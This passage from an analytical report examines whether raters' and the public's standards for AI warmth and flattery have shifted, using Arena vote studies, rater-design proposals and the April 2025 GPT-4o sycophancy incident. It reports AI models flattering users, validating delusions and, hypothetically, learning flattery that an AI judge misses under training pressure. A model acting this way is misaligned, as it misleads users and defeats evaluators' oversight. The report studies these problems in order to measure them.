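The ethics-board experiment would be easy to adapt. Participants would judge a few hundred replies. For half the participants, gross flattery would become rare as the session went on, and some people in each half would get feedback. Everyone would rate how flattering and how acceptable the same borderline replies were, once near the beginning and again near the end. Bringing participants back a week later would show whether any shift lasts beyond the session. Until someone does this, evaluators who use anchor items should also keep the surrounding replies the same, since those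 replies can change how people judge a fixed item.

### What raters have been seeing

Flattery doesn't seem to be becoming rarer across released models, although the thought experiment assumes it is. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages about economic and social decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including some that were current in September 2026. In each message, the user leaned one way, and a language model counted how many points in the reply supported or opposed that leaning. All 102 models gave more support than opposition, and all agreed with and flattered users on average. Since 2024, the share of supporting points has changed by −0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and separate scores for agreement and flattery show no significant trend either.

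AI models have become warmer. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

Both findings can be true because a model can become chattier, funnier and more personal without taking the user's side more often. A user who wanted to put all their savings into one company's shares might have received a dry list of pros and cons in 2023 and a friendly one in 2025, with the same number of pros. This is a little surprising, because when Kirk and colleagues steered a single model towards relationship-seeking, its sycophancy scores rose as well. But their experiment did nothing to limit sycophancy, whereas developers can train a model to be friendlier and also not to agree too readily.

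The periods and prompts also differ. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, so sycophancy may have risen early and then levelled off, and part of the rise in warmth may date from that early period. Their prompts were about decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, whereas the warmth prompts included requests for emotional support, which give a model more opportunity to be friendly.

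Scores had room to rise, since the version that Conlon and Schwardmann had instructed to be more sycophantic scored above all 102 models, so a ceiling doesn't explain the flat trend. A large rise would also have been hard to miss, because the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points a year either way. A greater worry is that the researchers had to change graders when the language model that did the counting went out of service. A newer version rated the models they added after April 2026, and if it counts fewer points as supportive, it could have hidden a recent increase.

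If users' experience has followed these averages, recalibration should have affected their judgements of warmth more than of flattery. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer in-between dots blue. By analogy, a reply that seemed too familiar in 2023 may seem normal now, even to someone who enjoys it less than before. Judgements of flattery should not have shifted in this way, because flattery has been about equally common since 2024.

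But few people's experience matches the average. Both analyses count every model equally, although most people use only one or two. A single update to a popular product can also change what millions of people read. Paid raters may see something different, because they often judge drafts from models still in training, which can be much more flattering or much colder than anything the company releases. A developer could find out what its raters are used to by storing each rating with the replies that the person judged just before it.

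## Whether the raters changed or were replaced

Habituation and recalibration happen within a person, but a group's average rating can also move because different people are in the group (a composition change). Companies hire new raters, and a product's users change as it spreads. On the public voting site Chatbot Arena, replacement doesn't seem to explain all of the change, because returning voters also came to reject replies more readily from models that hadn't changed. That evidence concerns AI replies in general, and there appears to be no equivalent for warmth or flattery.

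### A drop without a change of mind

Suppose a developer shows users the same set of warm replies in spring and autumn and asks whether each one is acceptable. Light users accept 70% of them and heavy users 40%. In spring, heavy users make up 20% of the pool, so overall acceptance is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64%. By autumn they make up half the pool, and acceptance has fallen nine points to 55%, although nobody has changed their mind.

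Now suppose that heavy users have also become slightly stricter and accept only 36%. Autumn acceptance is then 53%, which is 11 points lower than in spring. To split the drop between the two causes, let w be a group's share of the pool and a its acceptance rate, with 1 for spring and 2 for autumn, and add up over the groups:

composition = sum of (w₂ − w₁) × (a₁ + a₂) / 2

changed judgement = sum of (a₂ − a₁) × (w₁ + w₂) / 2

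| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | −0.3 × 70 = −21.0 | 0.3 × 38 = 11.4 | −9.6 |
| Changed judgement | 0 × 0.65 = 0 | −4 × 0.35 = −1.4 | −1.4 |

Averaging the two periods is a convention, and the developer could instead measure composition using one period's acceptance rates. Composition would account for most of the drop either way, with 9 of the 11 points using spring's rates and 10.2 using autumn's.

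The result depends on how the developer defines the groups. If "heavy" means heavy use this month, people can move from one group to the other. Someone who used the product lightly in spring and heavily in autumn may have become stricter because of the heavier use, but the formula would count their change of mind as composition. In the example, this could account for the entire 9.6 points. Grouping people by how much they used the product when they first joined avoids the problem. The opposite mistake is also possible. Autumn's heavy users may be different people from spring's, in which case even the 1.4 points could be composition. The developer needs records that follow individuals to tell whether the raters changed or were replaced.

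### New judges for old material

Search engine researchers reuse the same human judgements for years, so they have reason to check whether new judges would agree with the old ones. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), eight academics re-judged material from a popular 2019 collection with 43 search queries, and two of them worked on each query. The original assessors had graded texts for each query from non-relevant to perfectly relevant.

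Even when the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant, agreement between the new and original assessors was only 0.28 to 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of new assessors agreed somewhat better, at 0.34 to 0.47. The new assessors often lowered the original grades, but this doesn't show that standards had risen, because they re-judged every text originally graded above non-relevant but only a sample of the rest. Chance disagreement alone would therefore produce many reductions. The new assessors also raised the grades of 13% of 800 texts originally graded non-relevant.

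Assessors disagreed partly because they read the queries differently. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined someone whose sibling had the condition and who wanted to know what to expect. Another rejected nearly everything, having imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between them. Assessors from outside the United States had trouble with American topics. New raters of AI replies could differ in the same way. When judging whether a reply to a grieving user is too effusive, one rater might imagine it coming from a close friend and another from a bank's help desk.

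The ranking of search systems was much more stable than the grades. Its correlation with the original ranking (Kendall's tau) was about 0.88 to 0.90, so roughly 94 to 95% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. Systems built on large language models moved more than the others, and some fell significantly. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned newer systems to the 2019 assessors' opinions over the years.

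Replacing one annotator can greatly change a small panel's average. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), panels of three annotators labelled news articles and Reddit posts as stigmatising or not. In the third round, a PhD student replaced a professor. The student labelled 66.7% of the 150 texts as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators labelled 30.0% and 24.7%. The panel's average was therefore about 40%, compared with 27% for the returning annotators alone.

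Agreement across the whole panel fell from 0.62 in the second round to 0.22 in the third. The two rounds aren't directly comparable, because the texts were different and the team had introduced a new decision rule. But the returning annotators agreed with each other almost as well as before (0.49, down from 0.52), and the newcomer judged the same texts under the same rule as they did. The newcomer may have had a lower threshold for stigma, or may have missed the discussions in which the others had settled difficult cases, but neither would mean that anyone's standard had drifted.

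Larger panels reduce this risk. Suppose people's acceptance rates for the same replies vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a developer replaces a panel of nine with nine other people from the same population, the average will typically move by about seven points by chance alone. With panels of 100, it will move by about two.

### Tone in Arena's votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, has the largest public record of people judging AI replies over time. A visitor writes a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". As LMArena's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* explains, the site estimates each model's strength, s, with a logistic regression on the votes. This has the same form as the reward model's formula. To study style, analysts add terms for features of the replies:

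log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + g × (feature of A's reply − feature of B's reply)

The coefficient g measures how much a feature helps one reply beat another, after allowing for the strength of the models and the other features in the regression. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) estimated g for tone. A language model sorted replies into five tones, from very negative ("angry, sarcastic") to very positive ("extremely enthusiastic"), and the regression also included length, formatting and emojis.

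| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead in an even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 50.7% |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 50.4% |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | 48.9% |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 49.9% |
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% |

If one unit in the regression is a typical gap between two replies, as is usual, tone mattered far less than length. Tone looks more important in the raw results, where very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but those replies may also have been longer or come from better models. When the team left length and formatting out of the regression, the coefficient for very positive tone rose from 0.0285 to 0.0419.

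These coefficients describe choices between two replies, so they can't show what voters find acceptable. They also don't prove that tone caused the choices because, as the team notes, cheerful replies may be better in ways the regression doesn't include. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a similar French site, makes the same criticism of Arena's earlier work on style, which couldn't show whether style misled voters or was a sign of quality. The coefficients don't isolate flattery either, because the language model was told to ignore what the user had written and so couldn't judge whether praise was deserved.

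The tone voters prefer also depends on what they ask for. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users typed prompts like "Roast me". If such requests became more common one month, the coefficient for very negative tone could rise even though neither the voters nor their tastes had changed.

Other things change between months as well. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena votes from two periods, which differed in almost every respect:

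| | June to August 2024 | April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 55 | 52 |
| Prompts about writing | 23% | 14% |
| Prompts asking for practical guidance | 10% | 19% |
| Prompts about maths | 11% | 4% |
| Replies with a positive tone | 12% | 18% |
| Replies with an emoji | 2% | 15% |
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 563 | 995 |
| Votes for "both are bad" | 19% | 11% |

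(The figures for prompts and votes are for English only.) Only four of the 103 models appeared in both periods. The 2025 data identify voters only within a session, so it is impossible to follow anyone over time. The site also launched a new interface on 27 May 2025, which let people continue a conversation after voting and passed the winning reply to the next two models (LMArena, 2025). About 30% of votes in the data came from these later rounds. If voters' apparent taste for cheerful replies differed between 2024 and 2025, the cause could be the voters, the prompts, the models or the interface.

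No published estimate appears to break down Arena voters' taste for tone by date. Caoui pools the two periods into a single estimate. For an average prompt, a positive tone added 0.054 to a reply's value compared with a neutral one, but this effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.432. If tastes follow a normal curve, about 55% of voters preferred a positive tone and 45% a neutral one. When opinion is so evenly divided, a modest change in who votes could reverse the average preference. LMArena describes its style coefficients as "fairly stable" over about three months in 2025, but doesn't report tone separately.

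LMArena also fixes one model's score at 1114 each time it calculates the leaderboard. This gives the scale a consistent reference point, but it doesn't stop voters' standards from changing.

### Harsher verdicts from the same voters

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, dealt with several of these problems by using only models with fixed versions. They measured how often people voted "both are bad" in 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these models from May 2023 to August 2024.

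| Comparison | Rise in "both are bad", in percentage points a month |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all voters | 1.71 |
| Same pair of models, allowing for each voter's general severity | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Same pair of models, newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

These are large changes, since only 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". They didn't show in the site's overall figures, where the share was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last, because better models kept arriving. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. As with the search collection, rankings were much more stable than absolute judgements.

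The trend was at least as strong when each voter was compared with their own earlier votes, which would not be expected if a change in who was voting were the only cause. Newcomers were also stricter the later they joined. This may be because different kinds of people were joining, or because similar people had already got used to better models elsewhere.

A "voter" in these data is a network address. Several people may share an address, or it may pass from one person to another, so some of the change within voters could be replacement. If every address had passed from one newcomer to the next, the rise within addresses should have been about 1.25 points a month, as it was among newcomers. It was 1.90, or 1.50 after allowing for how many votes had already come from the address. Replacement could therefore explain much of the rise, but probably not all of it.

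Voters also wrote their own prompts, and may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and for conversation length, lowered the main estimate only from 1.71 to 1.57. For easy English prompts, the estimate was 1.30. The data don't include the text, so the researchers couldn't check whether people had become more demanding in ways the difficulty labels missed.

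The researchers use a model much like the cut-off model, in which a voter rejects both replies if neither reaches a threshold. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the votes whether voters raised the threshold or noticed more flaws in the same replies. They found that voters weren't harsher just after seeing a strong AI model, so any adjustment to better AI seems to have been gradual.

None of this shows that people became less tolerant of warmth or flattery, because someone who votes "both are bad" may be objecting to a factual error. It is also unclear whether the trend continued, because the data end in August 2024 and the raw share of these votes was much lower in 2025. Either models had begun to improve faster than standards rose, or the new voters, prompts and interface lowered the share.

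### Crossing raters with replies

To separate these causes, an evaluator needs old and new raters to judge both old and new replies, with the old replies as anchor items. Arena has almost no anchor items because visitors write their own prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that a prompt almost never appears with more than one pair of models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used fixed models, but those models still wrote new replies to new prompts.

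Suppose that an evaluator collects the following acceptance rates:

| | Old replies | New replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original raters, spring | 64% | |
| Same raters, autumn | 60% | 70% |
| New raters, autumn | 51% | 61% |

An evaluator who only had new raters judge new replies in autumn would see acceptance fall from 64% to 61% and might conclude that little had changed. The full table shows three larger changes. The original raters became four points stricter, the new raters were another nine points stricter than them, and the new replies were ten points more acceptable than the old ones. These changes add up to the three-point fall only because both groups preferred the new replies by the same margin. If the new raters had accepted 53% of the new replies, they would have preferred them by only two points, compared with ten for the original raters, and no single figure could describe the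 difference between the groups.

Original raters also have practice that new ones lack. To allow for this, the evaluator can recruit a large group in spring and randomly choose half to wait until autumn before rating anything. These reserve raters come from the same pool as the original raters but have no earlier answers to remember.

| Comparison | What it measures | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
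| Same raters and replies, spring and autumn | Change within people | Memory, practice and drop-out |
| Original raters in spring and reserve raters in autumn, same replies | Change over time without memory or practice | Reserve raters dropping out while they wait |
| Reserve and new raters in autumn, same replies | Difference between the old and new pools | Different rates of drop-out |
| Reserve and original raters in autumn, same replies | Effect of having rated before | Different rates of drop-out |
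| Old and new replies, same raters and week | Change in the model | Raters recognising the old replies |
| Same rater and reply, twice in one session | Noise | Memory of the first answer |

Memory causes the most trouble when the original raters return. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would hide drift. They may also find a joke or compliment stale because they have read that reply before, even if they aren't tired of the model's manner. An evaluator with 200 anchor items could have half the raters judge items 1 to 100 in spring and 101 to 200 in autumn, while the other half do the reverse. Every item then gets ratings in both periods, but no rater sees the same item twice.

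Repeating a few items without telling raters would then show how much memory affects their answers. If acceptance changes less on repeated items than on unfamiliar ones, raters are probably repeating their earlier answers from memory. Repeats within a session can also show how much of raters' disagreement with themselves in the two-week retests comes from noise.

The anchor items should range from plain to grovelling, with many near the point where people disagree. Developers should keep them out of training, or models may become fitted to those items, as seems to have happened with the search collection. Some items will eventually look dated, and replacing only a few at a time leaves each period with items in common with the one before.

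### Separating severity from time

With enough ratings, the evaluator can estimate all these differences together. A simple model is

log-odds of acceptance = b − s − d

Here b is how acceptable the reply is, s is how severe the rater is, and d is how much stricter people have become since the first period. Educational testers use models of this kind to adjust for strict and lenient examiners. If b is 1 and s and d are zero, the chance of acceptance is 73%. It falls to 62% if either the rater is half a point more severe or everyone has become half a point stricter over time.

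Severity and time have the same effect on a single rating, so the model can distinguish them only if some raters take part in both periods. If all the autumn raters are new, the evaluator could add one to d for autumn and subtract one from every new rater's s without changing the predictions. Likewise, if the raters return but all the replies are new, the evaluator can't separate d from b. A reserve group can take the place of returning raters, because random assignment makes its average severity the same as theirs, apart from chance.

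To find out whether people have changed their minds about warmth in particular, the evaluator can add a term:

log-odds of acceptance = b − s − d + g × w

Here w is the reply's warmth, which other people score once so that it stays fixed, and g is the change in taste for warmth since the first period. Estimating g for each period would provide the estimate by date that the Arena analyses lack. If people have become stricter about everything, d will rise while g stays at zero. If they have tired of warmth but not of plain replies, g will be negative. An evaluator who used only warm anchor items couldn't tell these two changes apart, and might make a model colder when users wanted it to be more accurate.

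The evaluator should spread the ratings over several weeks in each period, because a news story or a fault on the site can affect thousands of votes at once. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's data, allowing for influences shared by all votes in the same week more than doubled the margin of error. A comparison of one week in March with one in October would therefore look more precise than it is, even with a large number of ratings.

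Even this design can't fully explain why individual raters change. To distinguish habituation from recalibration, researchers also need ratings of how warm the replies seem and a record of what raters have recently seen. If the standards of people who rarely use AI changed as much as everyone else's, a shift in norms would be a more likely explanation.

### A frozen AI judge

Human raters are expensive to bring back, so an evaluator might use an AI model as a fixed reference. Language models can apply the Social Sycophancy Scale with results similar to people's. If an unchanged model scores this month's replies the same as last year's, but people accept fewer of this month's, the people have probably changed more than the replies. This comparison can't show whether the same people changed or others took their place.

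The AI judge must also stay the same, and a commercial chatbot can change while keeping its name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots repeated the same political judgements over a month. Scores generally differed less over the month than between chatbots. The main exception was Mistral, whose scores changed more, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. Every chatbot's scores also jumped, probably because the items came in a different order. Although these were political judgements, judging warmth would also require a saved copy of the model, identical instructions and a constant item order.

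Replacing the judge can also create a false trend. When LMArena switched to a different language model for labelling prompts, the share labelled "instruction following" dropped sharply because the new model was more selective.

One objection to a frozen judge is that it preserves the standard of a single period. A judge trained on ratings made in 2024 would keep giving high scores to whatever those raters liked, mistakes included, even if most people came to find it grovelling. This matters less if developers use the judge only to measure whether replies have changed, and let people decide what is acceptable.

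But even as a measuring instrument, the judge can go out of date. A model might learn a form of flattery that nobody used in 2024, such as treating every question as a sign of unusual insight, and a judge that had never seen it might score it as ordinary friendliness. Flattery would then appear to have declined. Training a model to satisfy the judge makes this more likely, because it rewards whatever flattery the judge fails to detect. Evaluators can test for this by having people score a sample of new replies for flattery in every period. If people and the judge still agree on the anchor items but have begun to disagree on new replies, the judge is probably out of date.

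## Whether publicised incidents change public norms

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it flattered them. A little over three months later, the company launched a more reserved model, and users complained that it was cold. Publicity about such incidents could change what the public thinks a model should do, but the evidence that it has done so is weak. Both sets of complaints could have come from people whose standards had not changed. Surveys show growing worry about AI and mental health, but none appears to have asked people to judge actual replies.

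### Norms, tastes and worries

A norm shift is a change across a population in what people think a model ought to do. Unlike habituation and recalibration, it should also appear among people who rarely use AI, because they can form a view from the news or from friends.

Suppose Maria reads about a chatbot that told people their hopeless business plans were brilliant. The story could affect her in several ways:

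- Her taste changes. She stops enjoying her own chatbot's compliments but doesn't mind other people getting them.
- She becomes aware of a risk. She now thinks flattery can harm vulnerable people but has no view on what a chatbot should be allowed to say.
- She notices more. She spots flattery in replies that she used to take as fair comment.
- Her norm changes. She thinks chatbots shouldn't give undeserved praise, even to people who like it.

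In the cut-off model, only a change of norm moves the cut-off, c. If Maria notices more flattery, the perceived flattery, f, rises, and she rejects more replies without becoming any stricter. Publicity could easily have this effect, since people learn from it what to look for, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have missed the sycophancy in the replies they read.

Worry can change norms, but it doesn't always. Many people worry about alcohol and still think adults should be free to drink.

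### Four premises

The claim that an incident changed the public's standard depends on four premises:

1. People heard about the incident.
2. People judged the same behaviour before and after it.
3. Their judgements changed by more than noise or composition change would produce.
4. No other event explains the change.

If one of these fails, the standard may still have changed, but the evidence can't show it.

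### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest account of what went wrong with the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, based on whether replies are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, among other things. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

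Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

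*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The new version, which staff called HH, had beaten the other candidates in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

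OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* described only "subtle changes to the way it responds". Complaints of absurd flattery began at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began fully reverting to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

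That earlier version was also sycophantic, although OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described its behaviour as "more balanced". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The most extreme version was therefore in general use for about four days, while a milder one remained the default until August.

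### A changed standard or a worse model

The speed of the complaints suggests that people were applying a standard they already had. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company's own testers had objected before the launch. The user in the earlier example has a cut-off of 6 and accepts a typical reply 84% of the time. If an update raises perceived flattery from 5 to 6.5 over a weekend, that user's acceptance rate falls to 31%, even though the cut-off hasn't changed.

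A/B testers liked a version that the public then rejected. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. This explanation fits the four-week warmth trial, in which early ratings overstated later enjoyment. But it doesn't fit the timing well, because many people complained after using the update for only a day or two.

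A fuller explanation is that the two groups were doing different things. The A/B test measured what users liked and wanted, through thumbs ratings, preferences and return visits, while the complaints were about what a model ought to do. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the hatred of HH to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may have been a small minority. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even one in 1,000 would have been half a million people. Some of these vocal users also went looking for flattery, as the cereal question shows, while someone asking an ordinary question may not have noticed any.

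This is the closest the case comes to meeting the second premise. People judged the same version before and after its launch, but not the same people, and the company and the critics measured different things.

More serious cases became public over the following months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. ChatGPT had told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. HH can't have caused most of these cases in its four days, and some of the troubling conversations had begun in March.

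Someone who laughed at the cereal café reply in April and was alarmed by the news in November may not have changed their standard, since the later cases were far worse. To show that their standard had changed, they would have to object in November to the cereal reply itself. That is quite possible, because learning what flattery can lead to is a good reason to tolerate less of it. But nobody seems to have asked people about the same reply both times.

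### The opposite complaint

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) describes how the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that day without a transition period. Many users found the new model cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. According to VentureBeat, he said OpenAI had "underestimated" how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them.

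Complaints that GPT-5 was too cold don't show that the April incident failed to turn the public against validation, or that it did so only briefly, because different people may have complained each time. If one user in 100 found the April update unbearably flattering and a different one in 100 found GPT-5 unbearably cold, each group would have numbered at least five million. Ten thousand upvotes is about one for every 70,000 of the 700 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week.

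People also objected to different things, flattery in April and a lack of warmth in August. Someone who wants a friendly model that doesn't praise bad ideas could have made both complaints without inconsistency.

People objected to more than GPT-5's coldness. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that developers complained of worse performance. Willison points out that GPT-5 chose automatically between several underlying models, which made its replies less predictable, and he quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and roleplay. Some people may also have missed a model they were used to. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes a similar protest in November 2026, when users called that model's retirement "painful" and said that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior. If people protest whenever a familiar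 model disappears, the protest in August 2025 is weaker evidence about warmth.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but let business customers keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a friendly style or adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to the company.

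The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o's manner, because only paying users could choose the model and they had to select it themselves. Defaults strongly affect which model people use, and Willison notes that many people had used GPT-4o in the first place because it was the default. Even 0.1% would be 800,000 people if it refers to the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

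A committed minority was still campaigning in October, eight months after GPT-4o was retired, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest version still available to outside developers, and one supporter proposed that it publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could run it themselves. The campaign's persistence shows how strongly some people feel, but not how many agree with them.

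ChatGPT also kept changing. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company made GPT-5.2's default manner "more conversational" on 22 January 2026 and its replies "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. If complaints about ChatGPT's manner rose or fell that winter, either update could have been the cause.

### What repeated surveys found

Complaints come only from people who choose to make them, so surveys are a better guide to the public as a whole. The most useful surveys repeat a question in the same words. Pew Research Center (2025) has asked Americans for several years whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned, and Pew Research Center (2026) adds responses from 3,488 adults. The polling company YouGov asked how concerned people were about AI making mental health problems worse. It also asked whether AI's effects on society would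 be positive or negative, in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and again in its *AI* (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of American adults about four months apart.

| Answer | Results | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025, 52% in June 2026 | Members of a standing panel |
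| Very concerned about AI worsening mental health problems (YouGov) | 35% in June 2025, 43% in spring 2026 | New sample each time |
| AI's effects on society will be very or somewhat positive (YouGov) | 32% in August 2025, 31% in spring 2026 | New sample each time |
| AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative (Annenberg) | 41.9% in February–March 2026, 39.5% in June–July | Mostly the same people |
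| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 48.9% in February–March 2026, 60.6% in June–July | Mostly the same people |

Some of Pew's respondents may have answered in several years, but its published trend compares whole samples and doesn't follow individuals.

It is unknown whether these people had heard about the GPT-4o update. By December 2025, 96% of Americans had heard of AI and 90% knew of tools such as ChatGPT, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, but those figures don't show how many knew about a four-day episode in ChatGPT's history. Even people who follow the news may not change their minds. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* combined a survey that followed people over time with an analysis of news content, and found that exposure to news did not influence views of ChatGPT's effect on society. An incident could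 still change views about something narrower, such as flattery. If it did, views should have changed more among people who had heard of it, so a survey would need to ask whether they had.

General concern about AI barely differed between Pew's surveys in August 2024 and June 2025, which came before and after the GPT-4o incident. It had risen much earlier, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. However, Pew's question is so broad that people could become much less tolerant of flattery without changing their answer.

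YouGov's mental health question is closer to the subject, and the rise of eight points is probably more than noise. Each of the 2026 surveys had a margin of error of about four points, which implies about six for the difference between two surveys of that size. But the first survey was in June 2025, more than a month after the rollback, so the rise can't show what effect the April incident had.

The rise could reflect events between the two readings, such as the GPT-5 launch, the lawsuit over the teenager's death and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation. It could also reflect general unease about AI, since YouGov found more people worrying that AI would cause the end of the human race than in March 2025. However, the share of people expecting AI to be good for society stayed level from August 2025 to the following spring. The South Carolina researchers, whose samples and questions differ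 from YouGov's, found that positive views of AI had grown into a majority by December 2025. People may therefore have been worried about mental health in particular, but the surveys can't show which event worried them.

Among adults under 30, the share very concerned about AI and mental health rose from 29% to 45%, but the share who would be comfortable with an AI therapist also rose, from 23% in August 2025 to 37% in spring 2026. The worried and the comfortable may be different people, or the same people may trust themselves with an AI therapist but worry about others. Neither question was about how a model should behave. An evaluator who used worry as a measure of norms would conclude that young adults had become stricter, while one who used comfort would conclude that they had become more lenient.

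### A shift within the same people

The Annenberg surveys are better for ruling out shifts caused by differences in who responded, because 1,241 people answered both. Among these people, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.7, so there was no clear change. Individual answers were only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys.

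Opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points among the same 1,241 people, with a margin of error of about 3.6. It also rose by about the same amount whether or not people used AI:

| Use of AI in the past month | Opposed in February–March | Opposed in June–July |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 64% |
| Light | 48% | 60% |
| Heavy | 48% | 60% |

A norm shift about AI personality should look much like this, with similar changes among users and non-users. Non-users can't have grown tired of a chatbot they never talk to, so that pattern would point away from habituation. The comparison is approximate because some people moved between the groups. The result concerns data centres, which people may oppose for reasons unrelated to how AI behaves. But it shows that public opinion can change a lot in four months and that a panel of this size can detect the change.

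Both surveys took place after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the earlier incidents changed public norms. The researchers asked about mental health only in the first survey, in which 48% expected AI to have a negative impact on "mental health and well-being" over the next 10 years and 17% expected a positive one.

Two other surveys come closer to measuring views on AI personality, but each provides only one reading. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 35% of AI companion users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. The survey counted anyone who had used AI for amusement or personal matters in the past six months as a companion user. The answer implies that these users have a limit for agreement, but without an earlier figure nobody can say whether that limit has moved. The University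 of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025) found that nearly half of people preferred AI that solves technical problems efficiently to AI that imitates human conversation and empathy. Its report came out in August 2025, the month of the GPT-5 backlash, which suggests that the people demanding GPT-4o's return didn't speak for everyone.

### A panel that spans the incident

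The most promising data come from "Evolution of AI perceptions", a study by the IWM, a research institute in Tübingen. It surveyed the same Americans every two months from September 2024 to July 2025, six times in all, according to Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues. About four of the surveys therefore came before the April incident and two after it. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes the aim as tracking how trust in AI, views of it and willingness to use it develop together.

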